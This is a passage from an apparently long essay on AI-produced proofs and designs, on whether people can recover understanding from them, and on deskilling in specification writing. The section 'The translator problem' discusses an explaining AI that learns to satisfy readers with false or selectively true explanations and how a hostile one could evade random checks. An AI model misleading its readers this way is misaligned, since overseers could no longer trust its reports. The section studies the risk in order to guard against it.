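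### Which theorems matter

Mathematicians knew that the Navier–Stokes problem mattered long before OpenAI announced a solution. Lehalle argues that most papers are different, because their authors have to persuade others that the question is worth asking. He recalls that when he and Pierre Cardaliaguet published a paper in 2018, much of the discussion with the journal was about whether to split it into theory and application. He and Cardaliaguet wanted to keep it as one paper, partly because the application showed why the theory was worth having.

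Reviewers could hold most of this discussion without following every step of the proof. They would need to know the field and see how the new statement connects to others. As with GNoME's crystals, judging relevance requires understanding, but much of that understanding is about the question and its context.

A theorem can also be important for its method, and then knowing the statement isn't enough. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that the zeros of the zeta function stay at least a fixed distance from one edge of the region where they could lie. The full Riemann hypothesis, which implies this, was proved only six weeks after OpenAI's release, so the weaker statement soon added nothing new about the zeta function. OpenAI's proof of the weaker statement may still be valuable if it contains ideas that work elsewhere, but only someone who understands the proof can find out.

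### What mathematicians want from a proof

The mathematician William Thurston gave the best-known argument that answers are not enough, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He wanted to replace the question "how do mathematicians prove theorems?" with "how do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?" (quoted in Collas, 2026). He compared people who only collect answers to beginners who use a computer to print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand why four colours were enough, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth.

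Thurston had also seen a field suffer from results that others couldn't absorb. In the 1970s he proved a series of theorems about *foliations*, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some advised others to stay away because Thurston would soon leave nothing to solve. He believed that many interesting questions remained. He partly blamed his papers, which were hard to read and didn't convey how he thought. When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he spent more time explaining his ideas, and many people took them up. This is one mathematician's recollection, but it suggests that a rapid series of correct proofs can discourage people from working on a subject even when much remains to be done.

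Tao extended the argument to AI in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI's release. His slides, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), describe problem solving as a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. When proofs were scarce, mathematicians usually had to develop new ideas and train new people to solve a hard problem, so counting solutions was a fair way to measure progress. Now an AI can produce the solution without either. Tao said that further blind optimisation of problem solving alone was "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore an area but are not the destination. People can learn more from failed attempts at a problem than from its answer.

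Other mathematicians welcome the answers. Marcus du Sautoy told the *Financial Times*, as relayed by Vedomosti, that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that he would probably have died not knowing the answer without it. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds that mathematicians have generally responded in a positive and encouraging tone, although they expect their daily work to change.

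Du Sautoy's experience is a fair objection to the idea that an answer has no value until the field has understood it. He wanted to know whether something was true, and now he does. But he had spent 40 years on the question, so he had much of the knowledge that gives the answer its meaning. A student new to the theorem would get less from being told that it was true. Thurston and Tao are mostly concerned with how that student learns to do mathematics.

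Neither of them has shown that using a checked theorem nobody understands is dangerous. In a separate argument, which IT之家 reports from a talk at UCLA on 16 October, Tao considers the risk in pure mathematics fairly well contained because people can check formal proofs. He is more worried about power grids, air traffic control, drugs and chips, where an AI's solution may be perfect in the mathematical model but not what people need.

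## Recovering understanding after the result

People who use a result before anyone can explain it may still get an explanation later, as doctors did with aspirin. If that usually happens, insisting on an explanation first mostly causes delay. Researchers have tried to recover the ideas behind machine-made proofs, game strategies and designs, with very uneven success.

### The Robbins conjecture

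Boolean algebra is the algebra of "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington gave three equations from which all its laws follow, and Herbert Robbins then proposed a different version of one of them. With x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x", his equation is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

"Or" and "not" satisfy it. If x is true, both inner sums are true, so their negations are false and the left side is true. If x is false, exactly one inner sum is false, so its negation is true and the left side is false. The hard question was whether all the other laws follow from this equation and the rules for reordering and regrouping sums. Huntington, Robbins and the logician Alfred Tarski failed to settle it.

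William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory wrote EQP, a program that found a proof in 1996 after an eight-day search. McCune (1996) describes the proof as automatic in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, but it relied on earlier human work. In *Robbins Algebra Lemmas*, he credits Steve Winker with showing in the early 1980s that it was enough to find two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). In Boolean algebra D can be "false", but nobody could assume that Robbins's equation guaranteed such an element. McCune also guided the search, and Mathesis Universalis (1997) quotes his account of making many runs, looking at the output and adjusting the settings.

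EQP's proof was short but hard to follow, because some steps substitute complicated expressions for no apparent reason. McCune published simpler proofs in 1997, and Bernd Dahn published a revised version for mathematicians in 1998. Grabowski (2001) drew on both in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* to write a version that the proof assistant Mizar could check. *The Robbins problem* argues that people can fill in and understand the computer's proof once they change the notation. A reader can follow every step of these versions, but it is less clear that they give a reason for the result that anyone could have guessed beforehand.

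### Shortening machine proofs

Machines can now do some of this rewriting. In 2025 Alex Gu and colleagues described ProofOptimizer, a language model that proposes shorter versions of Lean proofs and keeps those that Lean accepts. It shortened proofs of miniF2F problems by 87% on average and another AI system's proofs of the 2025 Olympiad problems by 49%.

Cutting the Riemann proof by 49% would still leave almost nine million lines. Abhishek Saha guesses that mathematicians could write it up in under 10,000 pages, which would be a much larger reduction. At 40 lines a page, 10,000 pages would be 400,000 lines, about a fortieth of the original, although some of that reduction would come from leaving out routine steps.

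A shorter proof can also be less informative. One command that tells Lean to search for the missing steps can replace fifty lines of code, but the reader then sees less of the reasoning.

Yu and Jia suspect that many machine proofs are hard to compress because each small step may be indispensable. ProofOptimizer's results are evidence against this for competition problems, where many of the steps were unnecessary. Yu and Jia also mention *proof mining*, techniques for extracting information that a proof contains but doesn't state, such as how quickly a sequence approaches its limit. They warn that these techniques rely on regularities in a proof and may fail on machine proofs that have none.

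### Theorems with no short proof

Some theorems have no short proof in a given system of axioms. If the system is consistent and includes ordinary arithmetic, no program can calculate a limit f(n) such that every provable statement of n symbols has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. Even if the limit is 10^(10^n), there is some n for which a provable statement of n symbols has only longer proofs. A program that could calculate such a limit could also determine whether any statement was provable, by listing every text up to that length and checking whether one of them was a proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this.

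Kurt Gödel's work supplies an example. Let S be a system that proves only true statements, and consider the statement "this statement has no proof in S shorter than a trillion symbols". If S had such a proof, the statement would be false, and S would have proved a falsehood. So S has no such proof, which makes the statement true. S does have a very long proof of it, which goes through every text of under a trillion symbols and confirms that none is a proof of the statement.

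This paragraph-long argument also establishes the statement, but it assumes that S is reliable, which S can't prove about itself. A statement can therefore have a short proof in a stronger system but no short proof in a weaker one.

Yu and Jia think it plausible that AI provers are producing proofs that can't be shortened much. The theorems about proof length show that some statements have no short proof, but not that AI provers are proving such statements. Logicians constructed the standard examples for the purpose, and nobody has shown that the Riemann hypothesis is one of these statements. A reader can grasp the main idea of a proof without going through every case, so even a theorem with no short proof could have a short partial explanation.

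### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside it for ideas that human players lacked. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, on the numbers that the network calculates for a position. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with several that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a v with as few non-zero weights as possible that satisfied

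v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers along the preferred and rejected lines. The preferred plan therefore always scores at least as high on the concept.

Schut and colleagues tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each candidate concept from example positions and apply it to new ones. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's own games didn't consistently account for them better than human games did. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

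Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them an explanation or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
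| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. An answer counted as correct if the player chose AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and concede that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes grandmasters who thought of AlphaZero's move but didn't choose it, so some of the improvement may have come from a greater willingness to trust such moves.

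In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the king, so AlphaZero could sacrifice its queen a few moves later, which would otherwise have lost. A strong player can follow this reasoning, but Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters seem to have learned part of a skill that nobody could put into words.

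### Go players after AlphaGo

Outside of experiments, records of professional Go show what people learned from machines. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. It used the program KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with KataGo's own choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs followed.

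Players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before these programs, a move that began a new sequence was on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, and other moves had improved too.

The players might have just memorised the machines' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at cases where memory would help little. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Players also improved at moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games have left every recorded sequence, and at replying to opponents who had departed from KataGo's line. They had evidently learned something they could apply to new positions, though the data can't show whether they could explain it.

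An earlier study suggests that players learned little from seeing the machine's moves alone. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves it had played. Leela Zero, a free program released in October 2017, also showed the moves it had evaluated, its estimate of the winning chances after each, and its predicted continuation. The professionals' play barely improved after AlphaGo but clearly improved after Leela Zero, though only in each player's first 50 moves of a game. Players on military service, who had little access to the programs, showed no such improvement.

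The additional information, which Shin, Kim and Kim describe as the AI's reasoning process, is closer to a set of answers to "what if" questions, since Leela Zero doesn't give reasons for its estimates. Players could also try out any position, so we can't tell from the study how much of the value came from the displayed information and how much came from being able to experiment.

Human players improved, but only slightly. *Computers and chess masters* cites an estimated gain of about two percentage points per decision, with larger gains for younger players. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds that the programs' effect on human openings was brief and modest by historical standards. It also reports that no human has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 could expect to win about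 one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

### Perfect play without an explanation

An *endgame tablebase* lists the result under perfect play of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, yet people still understand little about these positions. A program builds the table backwards by marking every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force checkmate in one move, and so on until it can mark no more. The method is easy to understand and has no hidden parts, but the seven-piece tables cover more than 400 trillion positions.

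In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a computer that had a rook and used a tablebase to defend. He started from a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves, but failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. After studying the ending for a few weeks, he tried again from a similar position and won on the 50th move, having learned enough to win, though not to play perfectly.

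Longer endings have been harder to understand. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a position with a rook and knight against two knights that takes 243 moves to reach a decisive capture. The chess writer Tim Krabbé thought a grandmaster understood such moves no better than a beginner. The grandmaster John Nunn did extract useful rules from the five-piece tablebases, but he needed whole books to present them. A tablebase gives the best move in each position but no intermediate goals, and some endings may have none that a person could remember.

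### A readable program and a strange experiment

Two of the clearest successes are machine-made designs. In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve that searches for short programs. One of its tasks was to find large *cap sets*. A cap set is a set of points, each with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line (lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other). In eight dimensions, FunSearch's program constructed a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

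The team also used FunSearch to find a related object in 12 dimensions, from which mathematicians can build very large cap sets. When the team read the program, they noticed that it treated the coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within any group left the object unchanged. Nobody had asked for this symmetry. The team then searched only for objects with this symmetry, which made the search small enough to run in higher dimensions.

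Mathematicians measure progress on this problem by a lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow as dimensions are added. The 12-dimensional object raised the best known bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202. Most of the improvement therefore came after people had understood something about the program.

The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues in Vienna wrote a program called Melvin that simulated arrangements of lasers, crystals and mirrors and kept those that produced a desired quantum state. One arrangement worked in a way the team didn't recognise. Krenn worked out how, and he and colleagues published the explanation in 2017 as *entanglement by path identity*.

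The idea uses crystals that occasionally turn laser light into a pair of photons. If either of two crystals could emit a pair, and the photons would follow the same paths in both cases, nothing reveals which crystal they came from. If one crystal emits horizontally polarised pairs and the other emits vertically polarised pairs, the photons are then *entangled*, meaning that neither has a definite polarisation of its own but measurements of the two always match. Physicists can use this principle to design new experiments without Melvin. Krenn and colleagues later built a program that draws each experiment as a network of points and lines and removes every unnecessary line to make the idea easier to see.

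### Why some attempts succeeded

| Source | What people received | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|
| EQP | A short proof with obscure steps | A proof that people can follow |
| AlphaZero | Example positions and preferred lines | Some skill, but no clear statement of the ideas |
| Go programs | Moves, winning chances and continuations | Better play early in the game |
| Tablebases | The result of every position | Rules for the simpler endings |
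| FunSearch | A short program | A symmetry that improved the next search |
| Melvin | A plan of an experiment | A general principle |

How easily people can understand an output seems to depend more on its form than its length. EQP's proof was short but needed rewriting, while FunSearch's short program described a large set of points and showed a symmetry that a printed list would have concealed. People can also run a program or simulate an experiment with one part removed to see what that part does.

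Schut and colleagues needed access to AlphaZero's network to find its concepts. Such access doesn't help with tablebases, because people already know everything about how the program works. Expert effort isn't enough by itself either, since strong players have studied tablebases for decades. But experts did the explaining in every successful case, and the AlphaZero study needed some of the best chess players in the world.

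These cases can't show how often recovery works. The factors vary together, and researchers are more likely to publish a principle they found than a design they failed to understand.

Timing also matters when people want to use a result now and explain it later. Mathematicians took about two years to make the Robbins proof readable, and nobody was at risk meanwhile. If engineers could explain a power-grid controller only two years after a blackout, the explanation would help them prevent the next blackout but not the first. Postponing the explanation is therefore safer for results that people can withdraw.

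### The translator problem

EQP, AlphaZero and Melvin had no model of human minds, and people interpreted their results by hand. FunSearch, by contrast, used a language model that had learned from code written by people, which may be one reason people could read its programs. A system with no model of human minds would lack that advantage, and as the number of results grows, there won't be enough experts to interpret them all.

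Developers could build a second AI, a *translator*, to explain the first one's results. But the translator would need a model of its readers, which would bring back some of the risk that the restriction on the first system removed. If developers reward the translator for satisfying readers, it may learn to do so with false explanations.

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied a common training method that rewards language models for answers people are likely to approve of. They gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at answering correctly. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a text and by 18.3% on programming problems.

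A false explanation can't make a sound checker accept a false theorem. But it can still defeat the purpose of having an explanation, and so can a true explanation that is selective. A translator describing the footbridge whose specification left out the wind could praise the design's economy without mentioning the missing bracing. It would say nothing false, but the engineers would be less likely to notice the mistake.

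One reply is to let the translator see only results that have already passed the check, and to send nothing back to the solver. The translator then can't alter a result, and the solver learns nothing about the readers. But the solver does learn about them if developers retrain it to produce results that readers find clearer. The translator can also influence the solver's work indirectly, because what it tells readers partly shapes the questions they ask next. The restriction also prevents the translator from seeing the alternatives that the solver rejected, which Schut and colleagues needed to find AlphaZero's concepts.

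Developers could also make the translator support its claims. If it states that a proof never uses a certain condition, or that a design would fail without a certain beam, a program may be able to check that claim. Such checks would catch many false statements but not a misleading selection of true ones.

Another approach is to reward the translator for how well readers predict new cases after an explanation, not how much they like it. The last stage of the AlphaZero study is a test of this kind. Ten random cases will reveal an error about 97% of the time if a false explanation makes the reader wrong in 30% of cases, but less than 10% of the time if it makes the reader wrong in only 1%. A hostile translator would therefore do better with explanations that rarely mislead, particularly if the 1% included the dangerous cases.

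The AlphaZero study also suggests a way to teach people without a detailed model of them. Schut and colleagues chose their teaching material by testing it on a weaker version of AlphaZero, which had learned nothing about people either. A system that has learned nothing about people could select examples this way and leave people to study them. But what helps a weaker machine doesn't always help a person, and the grandmasters improved on only eight of the 13 concepts. They also had to work out the ideas themselves, which takes time and an expert's knowledge of the subject.

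## Whether people keep the skill of writing specifications

If people can't count on recovering the ideas behind machine results, stating their questions well matters even more. The view that people need to understand only the question and the world model assumes that enough of them will keep the ability to write and judge specifications. Some older work on software and industrial automation suggests that this ability comes partly from solving problems. If so, people who leave all the solving to AI may slowly lose it.

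### Learning what to ask by trying to answer

By the early 1980s, some computer scientists were recommending that engineers finish a specification before anyone starts on the program. In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued that engineers have to develop the two together, partly because the available technology may not allow what the specification requires. For example, a specification may let a list grow without limit. A programmer who stores the list in a fixed-size block of memory has to set a maximum length, and someone must then decide what happens when the list is full.

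Building a program can also suggest improvements to its specification. A programmer who adds a search command to a text editor may reuse an existing routine that accepts wild cards, which are symbols that stand for any text. The people who wrote the specification may then realise that they want wild cards.

Swartout and Balzer's longest example is the controller for a machine that routes packages. Suppose the specification requires every package to reach its own bin. Someone designing the controller may notice that two packages can slide so close together that a switch has no time to turn between them. No controller can then meet the specification, so the people who wrote it have to state where the second package may go.

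An AI solver would preserve some of this feedback, because people would at least suspect the specification if the solver failed to find a controller. But they wouldn't hear about the wild cards, because nothing would lead a solver that only has to meet the specification to suggest improvements to it.

Berry and Wing (1984) compared two successful ways of producing software, starting with a specification and starting with a rough prototype. In both, programmers think carefully about the problem a second time when they write the final program, and Berry and Wing propose that this may matter more than anything else about the methods. Someone who hands a specification to an AI may think the problem through only once. But the second time could happen without programming, for example if a colleague wrote the specification again from the original request.

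### Naur's theory of programming

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argues that the most important product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, which he calls a *theory*. People who have it can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify the design and see how best to change it. He considers program text, documentation and specifications secondary, because he thinks they can't contain the whole theory.

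One of his examples is a compiler that a second group of programmers set out to extend, with full documentation and advice from the original group. Several of the second group's main proposals ignored useful features that the documentation discussed at length, and would have spoiled the design. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's advice. After about ten years, its original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

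Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and gives useful results. By that definition, a program that an AI wrote and nobody understands is dead from the start. Naur advises against trying to revive a dead program from its documentation, and would rather have a new team solve the problem from scratch. An AI could make this easy, since people could change the specification and ask for a new program. His argument about modifying programs therefore matters less if the AI is a good solver.

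Naur's argument about knowledge of the world matters more, because someone who writes a specification also has to know which parts of the world are relevant. Naur thinks newcomers learn this by working on the problem with guidance from people who already know it. His evidence is limited to a few cases he had seen or heard about at first hand. He complains that advocates of programming methods hadn't tested their claims in controlled experiments, but reports none of his own.

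### Operators who only watch

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, describes industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over if something goes wrong. Experienced operators can move the process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Operators who only monitor the computer lose this skill because they don't use it. They also stop adding to their knowledge of the process, which Bainbridge says "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness".

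She reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Similarly, people who learned to program without AI may write good specifications today, but their success is weak evidence about people who never solve a problem themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing data are much better for studying how workers use the skills they have than whether newcomers acquire them. It doesn't claim that AI has been shown to erode learning on a large scale.

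Bainbridge's argument that skills decline without use applies directly to solving problems, but not to writing specifications, because people who leave the solving to AI may write more specifications than before. To conclude that their specifications will get worse, we also have to assume that people learn to specify problems largely by solving them.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those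 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the study was not randomized, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

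| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the later colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. However, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors gained practice during the study, which could hide a loss, and some of them performed few colonoscopies in the last period. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

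### Programmers who learn with AI

Trials with programmers are closer to the question. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran one for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and reported it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts and on reading and debugging code. The AI group scored 17% lower and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

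The Decoder reports that the developers without AI ran into more errors specific to the library. Shen and Tamkin think these developers learned more because they had to resolve the errors themselves. This fits Swartout and Balzer's idea that people learn about a problem from failed attempts to solve it.

The results also varied with how people used the AI. According to InfoQ (2026), developers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The highest average, 86%, came from developers who had it generate code and then worked to understand the result. But these groups were small, because Shen and Tamkin sorted 26 people into six patterns of use, or about four people per pattern on average. The developers also chose how to use the AI, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions.

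Other studies are less worrying. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of 1,069 people learning to program. Where the final exam banned AI, students who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who had learned without it. The 95% interval runs from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher, so the data fit either a modest loss or a small gain. Where students could keep using AI in the exam, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher. Maier and colleagues call for long-term studies, including some on whether experienced developers lose skills.

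*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 69 novices aged 10 to 17. AI greatly improved their work during practice but made no detectable difference to how they did on a test without AI immediately afterwards. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), by contrast, people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was removed. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so those who found the puzzles harder may have asked more often.

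### How far these results carry over

None of these studies measured how well people write specifications. The researchers tested people on much the same task that the AI had helped with. In the view under discussion, AI solves problems and people specify them, so the concern is whether people who stop solving problems get worse at specifying them. Finding a polyp also depends mainly on noticing something on a screen within seconds, while people can take weeks over a specification, show it to colleagues and run automatic tests on it.

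*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a way to measure what people retain after they check facts with AI. Researchers would assign people to different kinds of practice, wait, and then test them on new claims without AI. A similar experiment could test specification writing. One group would write specifications and learn only whether the solver had succeeded, a second would also study the solutions, and a third would solve the problems by hand. A month later, everyone would write specifications for new problems.

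Suppose 70% of the specifications by people who had solved problems by hand had no serious errors, compared with 60% of those by people who had seen only the solver's verdict. Researchers would need about 350 specifications from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each person wrote several, because one person's errors tend to be similar.

### When specification becomes the main work

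Supporters of leaving the solving to AI can reply that people often lose one skill and gain a more useful one. Most programmers today don't write machine instructions by hand, but they can still say what a program should do. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, gives this some support. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer ask senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI tells them. They still ask about business rules, project conventions and the overall design, which are closer to what goes into a specification. But most participants also said they learn less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error.

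People might also get much more practice, for example by spending twenty hours a week on specifications instead of two. A fast solver and automatic tests could give them feedback on a draft several times a day. This works best where mistakes show up quickly, but someone who specifies a bridge may not find out for decades that she forgot about corrosion.

AI can also draft specifications, and ARIA is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions in them. But if AI writes the drafts, people stop writing specifications themselves, and Bainbridge's argument that skills deteriorate without use applies here too. An AI that guesses what people probably want also needs some model of people, so it can't be a human-blind system.

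Someone still has to judge whether a draft specification says what people want. Hoare (1996) describes software projects in which the best and most experienced designers review every part of a specification. He says finding a single error at this stage can justify the whole effort. These reviewers use judgement they gained on earlier projects, and it isn't clear how their successors would gain it if AI both drafted the specifications and solved the problems.

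Bainbridge describes a similar difficulty in industrial plants. If engineers install a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator can't be expected to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. The comparison only partly applies to specifications, because people usually know more than the AI about their own purposes. But they have to rely on the AI, or on someone with more skill, to show them the cases that matter.

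### Ways to keep the skill

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't practical. People who write specifications could specify a small problem every week or two and then solve it by hand. Trattner cites research on airline automation that found a decline in the skills pilots rarely practised, especially mental ones such as navigation. This supports regular practice but doesn't show how much is enough. Small problems may also teach people little about the mistakes that matter in very large ones.

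People can also study AI solutions that are short enough to read. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates revised construction engineering with AI or with lecture slides. On a later test without AI, students who had used a structured method for questioning it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only the slides, while students who had used AI without guidance scored only 0.09 higher. Trattner also describes an experiment in school mathematics, where unrestricted AI use led to worse results later and an AI tutor with built-in guidance largely prevented this. The trials concern schoolwork and university revision, but they suggest that the form of AI help matters as much as the amount.

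Reviewers could write down their own requirements before they see an AI's draft, so that they notice what the draft leaves out. Trattner proposes testing a similar rule in fact-checking, where users would have to judge the evidence before they see the AI's verdict.

Trainees can also practice on records of past failures. A trainer could give them an old specification with a known flaw, such as the definition of "on the ground" in the Warsaw accident, and ask them to find the flaw. Bainbridge recommends simulating rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. She warns against adding artificial failures to a working system, because operators would stop trusting it. For the same reason, trainers should keep planted errors out of live projects. None of the trials above tested whether such exercises improve specifications. Bainbridge also notes that nobody can simulate an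 unknown fault, so trainees need general strategies as well as examples.

Tests without AI could show who still has the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Its results are consistent with the idea that qualifying contests without AI admit people who use AI alongside their own practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. An organisation could set a similar test for anyone who approves specifications, but it would still have to train enough people to pass.

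This training may be hardest to justify where it is most needed. Bainbridge observes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Similarly, if AI solutions seldom revealed a mistake in a specification, reviewers would get little practice at finding mistakes, and their employers would have little reason to pay for training.
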